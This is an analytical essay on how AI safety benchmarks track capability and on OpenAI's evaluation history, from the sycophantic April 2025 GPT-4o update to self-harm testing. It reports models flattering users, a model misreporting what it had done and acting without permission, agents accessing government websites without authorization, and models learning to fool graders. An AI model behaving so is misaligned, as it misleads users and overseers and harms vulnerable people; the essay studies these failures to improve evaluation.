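In the invented table, a developer that replaces model C with model D can accurately announce that truthfulness rose from 40 to 60, even though resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90 to 80. The developer may have done no safety work, since more computing power could be enough to raise the truthfulness score. Ren and colleagues had estimates of the computing power used to train 21 real chat models, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the models' TruthfulQA scores.

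How closely a measure of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, tracks general capability can depend heavily on the formula. Suppose one model answers two-option questions with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, while another answers with 95% confidence and gets 95% right. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common metric on which lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. The second model scores about five times better because it is more accurate. In the study, the correlation with accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, was 0.96 for Brier results and 0.20 for root mean square calibration error, which leaves out the accuracy component.

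Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing happens. Companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and people tend to accept work by well-known safety teams as safety research without asking what it improves. Only the first two require intent to impress. The correlations show that safetywashing would be easy, but they don't show how often developers do it.

### What has changed with newer models

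The 26 chat models were all open-weight models, which anyone can download, from around 2023 and 2024. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument on newer systems, and they also find that how closely safety scores track general capability depends on the test.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, scored 15 models on capability and safety (avoiding harm). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on safety. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score and the widest gap between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of risky behaviour by AI agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and models' ratings on LMArena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and among the most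 vulnerable.

In *LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, agents that followed instructions better generally behaved more safely during long tasks on a computer. The comparison left out runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so weak agents were not counted as safe merely because they failed. But capability alone did not make an agent reliably safe.

Safety is also harder than capability to reduce to one number. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and what the paper calls contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones appeared here too, with correlations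 between −0.67 and −0.77. Desai and colleagues likewise found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently.

Whoever chooses a safety test has more influence than whoever chooses a capability test, because the choice of safety benchmark can change which model looks safest. Most capability benchmarks will put models in roughly the same order.

### Weak models can look safe

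A safety score can also fall as capability rises, because weak models are too incompetent to do harm. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested eight agents that operate a phone at 684 moments when the next action mattered for safety. In one, a user has asked for a song and the screen shows a paid subscription. The agent can ask before paying (safe), pay without permission (unsafe), or tap somewhere irrelevant.

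The agent AutoGLM took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10.4%, so a metric that counted only harm would rank AutoGLM as slightly safer. But AutoGLM chose the safe action in only 19.0% of cases, compared with 62.0% for Gemini, and did nothing relevant in the remaining 71.5%. Its apparent safety could disappear if its developer made it better at using a phone.

Tang and colleagues found that general ability had a correlation of 0.91 with taking any relevant action, but only 0.24 with choosing the safe action in cases where the agent took a relevant one. With only eight agents, neither estimate is precise, but the difference is large. In a separate check, removing the screenshots cut unsafe actions from 13.0% to 4.1%. On a metric based only on harm, an agent would therefore score as safer simply because it could not see the screen.

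### What a high correlation can hide

A property can matter for safety and still improve with capability. A model that invents fewer drug doses is safer for people with medical questions, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve with capability, but they argue that if larger models will solve a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. They add that capability raises other risks, such as weapons knowledge, so better scores on truthfulness do not mean that overall risk has fallen.

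The argument is persuasive for research funding but less so for someone choosing a model today, who needs to know how often the model is wrong and has little reason to care whether scale or safety research made the difference. A correlation of 0.81 also means that capability accounts for only about two thirds of the variation in models' TruthfulQA ranks (0.81 squared is about 0.66). The rest could partly reflect differences between developers.

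A correlation also doesn't show that capability caused the higher safety score, because developers may train their larger models more carefully. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) found evidence of this in a simulated therapy chatbot. The researchers gave 11 of the models from the 2024 study further training that rewarded them for pleasing users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful habits. After this training, the larger models behaved less harmfully than the smaller ones. But two medium-sized base models behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models, so the protection seems to have come from safety training rather than size. In two other settings, larger models behaved worse.

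### The choice of models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how easily a correlation can change when researchers add models. They tested AI agents on several safety benchmarks, including R-Judge, in which a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20. The correlation between this ability and refusing harmful tasks was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 with 18. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

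The 2024 study used more models, but its margins of error are still wide. For 26 independent models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 0.7 for a correlation of 0.40, and about 0.6 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.81. The clearest results are therefore fairly secure, but a benchmark near the 0.40 cutoff could belong on either side. The true uncertainty is larger because eight of the 26 models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, so they were not independent.

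A benchmark's correlation with capability can also differ between chat and base models. On ambiguous BBQ questions, it was −0.37 for chat models but 0.31 for base models. For human-written jailbreaks, it was −0.31 for chat models and −0.79 for base models. Changes in how a developer trains its models can therefore change whether a benchmark tracks capability, so Ren and colleagues recommend measuring the correlation regularly.

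### Low correlation is not validity

A test that assigned scores by coin toss would have almost no correlation with capability, but it would not measure safety. Ren and colleagues state that a low correlation does not indicate a benchmark's quality, and R-Judge shows why. Its main metric, the F1 score, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

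The F1 score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. A metric that counts only the share of harmless records a model recognises had a correlation of 0.16. A program that always answers "harmless" would get a perfect score on this second metric, even though it looks better when metrics are judged by how separable they are from capability.

Eshuijs and colleagues also checked whether seven safety benchmarks could predict which of their 11 models would learn harmful behaviour, and most could not. Discrim-Eval, which tests for discrimination in decisions about people, was correlated with less harm in the therapy setting and more harm in a political one. With 21 comparisons, about one would look statistically significant by chance. The sycophancy benchmark did better, with a correlation of −0.87 with harmful behaviour in a setting where users sought approval for risky decisions. But capability alone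 reached 0.90 in that setting, so the benchmark may have added little.

This was a demanding test, because a benchmark can measure a model's current bias well without predicting what the model will learn under a new reward. Still, a low correlation with capability did not guarantee useful predictions.

### Separability as a criterion

Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety research as work on goals that are empirically separable from general capability. They ask the creators of new safety benchmarks to report how strongly scores correlate with capability and to design tests that keep this correlation low. MASK, a later test meant to separate honesty from accuracy, is one attempt at such a design. Ren and colleagues also ask developers not to claim better safety unless they have made differential progress, meaning that safety improved more than capability alone would explain.

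A less restrictive option would be to keep the correlated tests and compare each model with others of similar capability. Ren and colleagues doubt that this would last. They write that image recognition researchers proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later work drifted back to metrics that did not. Wang and colleagues would instead require a safety score to come with a statement of what it measures, how the tester calculated it and which models were included. They argue that a score's validity depends on how it is used, so the same test may be suitable for one decision and misleading for another.

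Reporting how strongly a safety benchmark correlates with general capability takes little work and gives readers useful information, so there is little reason not to do it. Requiring a low correlation is harder to justify, because it would exclude benchmarks for some failures that hurt people now.

Several of the people who proposed the criterion had a stake in it, because they had helped create HarmBench and MACHIAVELLI, where scores do not rise with capability. However, members of the same group also created ETHICS, which has one of the highest correlations with capability in the study, so the method did not simply favour their own tests.

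### The review of 210 safety benchmarks

The January 2026 review by Yu and colleagues looked at how people design safety benchmarks and did not measure correlations with capability. The team sorted 210 benchmarks by how well people understand the risks they test:

| Type of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known and well understood | 170 | Toxic answers to a fixed set of prompts |
| Expected but poorly understood | 33 | New jailbreaks found by automated search |
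| Understood in other fields but rarely tested as a safety problem | 5 | Failures on data unlike the training data |
| Unforeseen | 2 | Harmful behaviour that emerges when several models interact |

Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) state the limits of the risks they cover. 79 (38%) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard, so in most cases the creators decide for themselves what counts as harm. Almost all (94%) acknowledge some uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and treats the exact counts as indicative.

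Most of the benchmarks are also far simpler than real use. About 68% test a single request and answer, and 89% use a fixed dataset. Ren and colleagues suspected that fixed tests of robustness are more prone to safetywashing than attacks that adapt to the model. But a benchmark with fixed data does not necessarily track capability, since their jailbreak prompts were also prepared in advance and scores on them did not track it.

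Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators state what they leave out, estimate how common and how severe each harm is, and revise their tests with help from affected communities. To demonstrate, they built a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases. But the team estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, largely because they assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59% of these teenagers and Claude 3%.

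The estimate depends on rough assumptions about how teenagers use chatbots. An AI grader scored the responses, and it agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of a sample of 30. Even with perfect data, a health authority deciding which company to approach first would need the estimate of total harm, while a parent choosing between the two chatbots would need the failure rate.

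## The sycophantic GPT-4o update that passed OpenAI's tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the flagship model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. A sycophantic model tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. The update had done well in testing, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran and why it released the update. Most of the public evidence about the decision comes from this account. OpenAI had an interest in how the account made it look, but it also made admissions it had little reason to invent.

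### Training and testing the update

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI scores the model's answers to prompts using reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts, so its choice of metrics shapes the model before anyone tests it.

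For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran four kinds of checks on the combined model. The last was an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who still have the old one.

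| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed datasets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | The impressions of experienced staff who spent time with the model | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No separate result published, but a failure could have blocked the launch |
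| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | The users who tried it seemed to like it |

The expert testers did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The company had to decide whether a few subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores, and it chose to launch.

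### Five days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It expected users to notice little difference, so it did not announce the update in advance. Staff watched the feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with the user's message, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

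The episode was short, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation. The pre-release checks missed a problem that became clear within a weekend of real use, but finding it this way exposed the public to the faulty model.

### Why a larger A/B test would not have helped

OpenAI relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked. If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, a reward signal based on approval makes the model more agreeable, and the change then looks like an improvement in an A/B test based on approval.

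Suppose that users approve of 70% of frank answers and 80% of equally useful flattering ones. The old model flatters in 10% of its answers and the new one in 50%. Approval rises from 71% to 75%, although the answers are no more useful. With 1,000 ratings for each version, the margin of error on the four-point gain is also about four points. With 100,000 ratings for each, it shrinks to about 0.4 points. The larger test would make OpenAI far more confident in the gain without showing that flattery caused it.

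OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can press thumbs-up long before finding out whether the advice was good. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer. ChatGPT's feedback buttons let users rate answers to their own prompts. A rater with no stake in the user's plans might prefer a franker answer.

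Users who rate responses may also differ from those who don't. Lambert understands why a frustrated user would press thumbs-down, but he has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up. He suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the ratings and then fitted GPT-4o too closely to its predictions. His explanation fits OpenAI's account, but he inferred it from outside the company.

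### A missing metric, a biased metric or a bad decision rule

The evidence most strongly suggests that OpenAI lacked a metric it needed. The company says that no release test tracked sycophancy, and good results on other tests could not make up for this. Ren and colleagues had found that more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic, so high scores in maths and coding were no evidence that a model wasn't sycophantic. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, whereas sycophancy can harm people who ask for advice in good faith. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process.

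A sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI later published a sycophancy score for the then-current version of GPT-4o, but not for the April version it had withdrawn, so outsiders cannot check whether that version would have scored badly. Even if it had, OpenAI would have needed a threshold for the score, or someone willing to overrule the A/B test.

There is also good evidence that the A/B test used biased metrics, at least for judging whether the model served its users well. Thumbs, preferences and usage can accurately show what people like, but they mislead when a developer treats them as a measure of what is good for people. The evidence that thumbs data made the model sycophantic in the first place is weaker. OpenAI says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift, and it does not describe an experiment that retrained the model without the new signal. Memory made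 sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

OpenAI's account describes a judgment made for this launch and mentions no rule that measurements take priority over expert judgment. In practice, though, the process favoured measurements, because safety evaluations could block a launch while doubts about a model's personality had no comparable formal power. Lambert thinks the preference goes deeper than procedure, because AI researchers and engineers are used to trusting what they can measure over a gut feeling.

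The decision was also harder than it looks in hindsight. Lambert notes that slightly odd models are common and that it can be hard to say what is wrong with them. If, for example, one update in ten were bad, and testers felt uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones, they would flag 8 bad updates and 27 good ones out of every 100. A company that cancelled every flagged update would lose more than three good ones for each bad one it stopped.

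However, a vague warning may be too weak a reason to cancel an update but still a good reason to delay it. OpenAI could have taken a week or two to ask the testers what bothered them and build a quick test for it. The company itself considered the change subtle, so waiting would have done little harm compared with the risk of giving hundreds of millions of people a worse adviser.

Lambert reports that several respected members of the AI community believed OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew the update only because of the backlash. He disagrees, partly because people who train model behaviour at leading companies told him that keeping users engaged was not among their concerns. Outsiders can't verify those conversations, but a developer that sincerely wanted to please its users could have made the same mistake without intending to make the model flattering.

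### A new rule and a new score

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat issues such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It had previously used tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. It also committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements or expert impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It planned to add sycophancy tests to the release process and let some volunteers try models early.

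This rule addresses conflicts between numbers and experts, but OpenAI still decides when a concern is serious enough. The promise doesn't specify a threshold, how many testers must object, or who settles disagreements. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because a fixed threshold would not help with a problem that nobody has learned to measure, but that flexibility also makes the promise hard for outsiders to check.

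The first published sycophancy scores came in August 2025, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had collected conversations resembling real use, scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. The company preferred this to relying on the system prompt, which is easier to change but has less effect on a model's answers. It then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that might elicit sycophantic answers. Lower scores are better:

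| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main, the faster GPT-5 model | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before answering | 0.040 |

The gpt-5-main score of 0.052 is 64% lower than GPT-4o's. The system card does not explain what this score means, such as whether about 5% of answers were sycophantic or many were mildly so. It also does not give a score above which OpenAI would block a release.

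### Training on the test score

Using the score as a reward was a reasonable response to the April update, when training did too little to limit sycophancy. But under Goodhart's law, it also makes the score weaker evidence of success, because a model can improve its score either by becoming less sycophantic or by learning what the grader overlooks.

In an invented example, a model openly flatters users in 10% of its answers before training and quietly accepts their mistakes in another 5%. The grader detects only the flattery. Training cuts the flattery to 2%, but quiet acceptance of mistakes rises to 8%. The reported rate of sycophancy falls by 80%, from 10% to 2%, while the true rate falls by only a third, from 15% to 10%.

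The seriousness of this problem depends on how much the training and the test had in common. If OpenAI tested the model on conversations it had also used in training, the model might do well on those and worse on others. Using new conversations would fix that, but if the same grader scored both training and the test, the test would still miss any flaws the grader couldn't detect. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the conversations separate or used different graders.

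OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of gpt-5-main's answers to real users during early A/B tests. Compared with the latest GPT-4o, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paid users. These reductions are close to the 64% in the fixed test, which suggests the improvement was not limited to the test messages. The evidence is still preliminary, and OpenAI gives no sample size or margin of error. It also reports only the relative change, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of answers to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%.

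This second measurement also shows that A/B testing was not the underlying problem in April. An A/B test can measure how often users approve of answers or how often the answers are sycophantic, and a model can pass on one measure and fail on the other. The evidence would be stronger if people outside OpenAI scored the sampled answers, using a definition of sycophancy that was not used in training.

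### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI's concerns about a model's behaviour did stop a release. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Zeff reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model adheres to what people want. It was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

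The decision is evidence that behaviour can now block a launch at OpenAI, which included deception in its 2025 list of possible grounds for doing so. The company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra even though it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone. Jain said that the model had become more persistent, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story. Persistence helps a model finish its work, but it may also make the model more likely to exceed its instructions.

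The delay may have set OpenAI back less than it first seemed. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next models on 17 November, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that releases models this often can skip one without falling far behind, although OpenAI couldn't be certain in September that the next one would pass.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case does not test the hardest part of OpenAI's 2025 promise, which is to trust people's impressions over favourable scores. OpenAI faced that choice with GPT-4o, when some experts had doubts despite good scores, but GPT-6.1 Astra's alignment tests showed problems and the researchers agreed. The reported problems did not include sycophancy either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the predecessor, has sections on deceiving users and obeying restrictions but none with sycophancy in its title, though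 OpenAI may have measured it under another heading.

OpenAI had other reasons for caution. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. NPR notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, as technology companies faced pressure over the misuse of their models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. The shelving may therefore have had more to do with the recent trouble with agents than with the rule OpenAI made after GPT-4o.

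## OpenAI's move from single requests to long conversations

OpenAI tests its models for disallowed content, meaning answers that its policies forbid, such as encouragement of self-harm. Until mid-2025 it relied mainly on single, direct requests. It has since moved in stages to long conversations, which are closer to how people talk to a chatbot about their troubles. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, and the difference between the old and new tests became part of the lawsuit.

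### How the tests changed

| Test | When OpenAI introduced or reported it | What the model faces | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | Before July 2025 | Direct requests for disallowed content | The answer |
| Production Benchmarks | July 2025 | Difficult fixed conversations that resemble real use, most with several exchanges | The final answer |
| Simulated users | Ahead of GPT-5.3 Instant, by March 2026 | A simulated person who reacts to what the model writes | Every message from the model |
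| Hidden intent | September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra | Conversations in which usually no single message reveals a harmful intention | Whether the model notices the signs and responds safely |

An AI grader judges the answers. For most of this period OpenAI called the score not_unsafe. A score of 0.9 means the grader found 90% of the answers within policy. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI renamed the score "safe completion rate" and counted the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI writes the policy, selects the conversations and runs the grader, so it controls nearly every decision that affects the score.

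OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online. It wrote at the time that the standard set had become relatively saturated and that it would soon stop publishing those results.

On the harder Production Benchmarks, the faster GPT-5 model, gpt-5-main, did worse than GPT-4o in several categories. OpenAI attributed some of the drops to noise, but those for threatening hate and sexual exploitation were statistically significant. Its researchers read the answers about sexual exploitation and judged the violations to be low in severity. Outsiders can't check that judgment, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have switched to this test just before launching its new flagship if it had only wanted flattering results.

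In a test that uses a fixed conversation, the earlier answers are already in the transcript, and the model under test adds only the last one. The test can show how the model responds once a conversation has gone wrong, but not whether the model would have let it go wrong. With a simulated user, an early mistake can change everything that follows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives this as the main reason for adding simulations, along with saturation in some of the company's earlier tests.

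### The two scores in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents' lawsuit claims that GPT-4o scored 100% on single prompts about self-harm but only 73.5% in multi-turn dialogues. Both numbers match results that OpenAI published the same month the parents sued, in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models and compares them with older ones:

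| Model | Standard set, all self-harm | Production Benchmarks, self-harm intent | Production Benchmarks, self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.849 | 0.735 |
| o4-mini | 1.000 | 0.862 | 0.901 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.995 | 0.950 | 0.910 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.984 | 0.893 | 0.899 |

On the newer set, GPT-4o scored 73.5% for instructions for self-harm and 84.9% for conversations in which a user expresses an intention to self-harm. The standard set combines the two topics, so it would be fairer to compare the 100% with both newer scores, or with their simple average of about 79%.

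Longer conversations may have made GPT-4o less safe, as the lawsuit's comparison suggests, but the two numbers aren't enough to establish this because OpenAI also made the test harder. It deliberately made the Production Benchmarks difficult, and their requests are less straightforward. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would have to give the model the same request twice, once at the start of a conversation and once after many exchanges.

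Comparing models on the same set supports the parents' more general complaint about the old test better than the drop from 100% to 73.5% does. GPT-4o had a perfect score on the standard set, half a point ahead of gpt-oss-120b, but was 17.5 points behind on instructions for self-harm in the newer set. OpenAI therefore could not tell from the standard set that GPT-4o was weaker than its other models in difficult conversations.

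Even the comparison between models could be somewhat unfair to GPT-4o. OpenAI built the newer set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and GPT-4o was ChatGPT's flagship at the time. If many of the cases came from GPT-4o's failures, it would score lower than an equally safe model with different weaknesses. OpenAI also usually reports the latest version of an older model, so the score may not apply to the version Raine used in the months before his death.

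In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training can weaken as a conversation grows. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release* reports that the company denies responsibility for the death and says ChatGPT encouraged the teenager to seek help. The claim and the denial are the positions of opposing parties, not findings by a court. The scores can't settle the dispute either, since an average over difficult test cases is weak evidence of what happened in one person's conversations.

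### The October 2025 retest

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published later that month, compares the update with the 15 August version. It uses two test sets that did not exist when the August version launched. One covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the other covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

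The emotional reliance score rose from 0.507 for the August model to 0.976 for the October model, and the mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926. The share of answers that broke OpenAI's policy therefore fell from 49.3% to 2.4% on emotional reliance and from 72.7% to 7.4% on mental health.

The low scores confirm that OpenAI released the August model without a test for failures that OpenAI could later produce on demand. The company knew about the gap. Its August system card said that OpenAI was researching emotional dependency and mental distress, and that these problems were hard to measure, partly because they seemed rare. A random sample of conversations would reveal little about rare problems, but a developer can still collect difficult examples, as OpenAI then did.

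OpenAI built both test sets around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, so low first scores were almost guaranteed. The company says the error rates do not represent average use. The retest therefore does not show that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of conversations with users in a mental health crisis in August.

This way of choosing cases can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models each mishandle 10% of conversations, and a developer builds a test from the conversations the first model mishandled. If the first model repeats its mistakes, it scores close to 0. If the second model's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it mishandles 10% of the test and scores 0.90. If it shares half of its mistakes with the first model, it scores 0.50. Either way, the second model looks far safer than the first, although the two are equally safe in ordinary use.

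The October model was an update of the August one, so the two probably shared many weaknesses, and selection alone is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Scores on the older Production Benchmarks offer a rough check. Across the 11 older categories, the October model gained an average of 5.4 percentage points, compared with 47 points for emotional reliance and 65 for mental health. Its scores on the two self-harm categories rose from 0.874 to 0.933 and from 0.805 to 0.890, meaning violations fell by a little under half.

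These smaller gains suggest that the update made the model safer beyond the two new sets. But the much larger gains came on cases OpenAI had just collected, while it was training the model to handle the same kinds of conversation. Some of the difference must come from that training, and some may come from fitting to the test, a doubt that also applies to GPT-5's sycophancy score. The published scores don't separate these two effects.

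### What the clinicians found

For the October update, more than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI improve how ChatGPT recognises distress, responds to it and guides people towards support. Experts also judged ChatGPT's answers, which gives a check on the automated scores.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports a much smaller improvement in the experts' assessment than in the company's automated test. In a sample of 677 from challenging mental health conversations, the experts found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. On the automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, compliance with the desired behaviour rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%.

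The results differ partly because the experts compared the new model with GPT-4o, whereas the automated test compared it with the previous GPT-5, from August. The different baselines are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the new model fell short in 8% of cases and this was 39% fewer than GPT-4o, then GPT-4o fell short in about 13%, which would make the August GPT-5 more than five times as bad as the model it replaced. It is more plausible that the experts applied a different standard from the grader or saw different conversations.

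How much the update appears to have helped therefore depends on which figure a reader uses. OpenAI summarised the change as a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. The 39% is probably the most useful of these figures for judging quality, because people with clinical training made the assessment, but it doesn't measure what changed between August and October.

The experts' involvement makes the tests more credible but not independent, because OpenAI decided how to turn their advice into a policy, and its grading model applied that policy to produce the 0.926.

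### Have later models learned the test?

According to OpenAI, scores on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance fell with GPT-5.1, after gains in October 2025, and improved again with GPT-5.2. The decline suggests that the October gains were fragile, or at least that they did not automatically carry over to a new model. It also shows that the tests could still produce unfavorable results after OpenAI had started working on the problems they measured.

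OpenAI uses the tests to improve its models and credits the simulated users with "continued improvements in safety performance". A developer would be foolish to ignore a test that reveals dangerous answers, but Goodhart's law applies to these scores too, so they can become less reliable measures of safety once they are targets.

In GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker that had not generated any training data. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it disclosed that two prompt injection tests came from the same data as the training, so they could not measure how the model would handle new attacks. OpenAI's descriptions of its mental health tests don't cover how the test prompts relate to the training data, and a sentence on this would make the scores considerably easier to interpret.

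Readers can't follow the October scores through 2026 either. By August 2026, OpenAI had moved mental health and emotional reliance from its main table to the results for tests with simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that month's ChatGPT models, advises against comparing scores from different cards because policies, graders and data change. Readers can therefore compare models only where OpenAI chooses to rerun the tests.

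### A lower score and a release

The same card has the clearest published results from the simulated users. The table shows the models that OpenAI used as ChatGPT's default, or close to it, in 2026:

| Topic | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.989 | 0.961 |
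| Self-harm | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

Two of the three tests had little room for improvement from the start. GPT-5.3 Instant, the first model tested with the simulated users, scored above 0.98 on mental health and emotional reliance. This could mean that the model was very safe on these topics or that the simulated users were not demanding enough.

Scoring each message separately also makes the results look better. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, so one dangerous message in a long conversation has little effect on the score. Suppose each conversation contains 20 messages from the model. If violations occurred independently, a score of 0.967 would mean that about 49% of conversations contained at least one, and a score of 0.901 would mean about 88%. If every message in the affected conversations broke the policy, the shares would be only 3.3%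 and 9.9%. The share of conversations with a violation would be a better measure of the risk to a person in crisis, and OpenAI could calculate it from the same data.

On self-harm, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced, with the share of messages that broke the policy rising from 3.3% to 9.9%. It was still better than GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI released it, explaining that undesirable responses had not increased in online testing with real users. The company promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

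As with GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to encouraging data from real users than to a warning. This time, though, the data measured harmful answers rather than approval, so they were a much better reason for reassurance.

The reassurance it gives depends on the size of the online test, which OpenAI does not report. Suppose that 5 in 10,000 answers are harmful and a new model doubles the rate. A developer would need about 47,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. ChatGPT easily has enough traffic for that, but the relevant conversations are only a small part of it. A grader that wrongly flagged even 0.1% of safe answers would also flag more safe answers than harmful ones.

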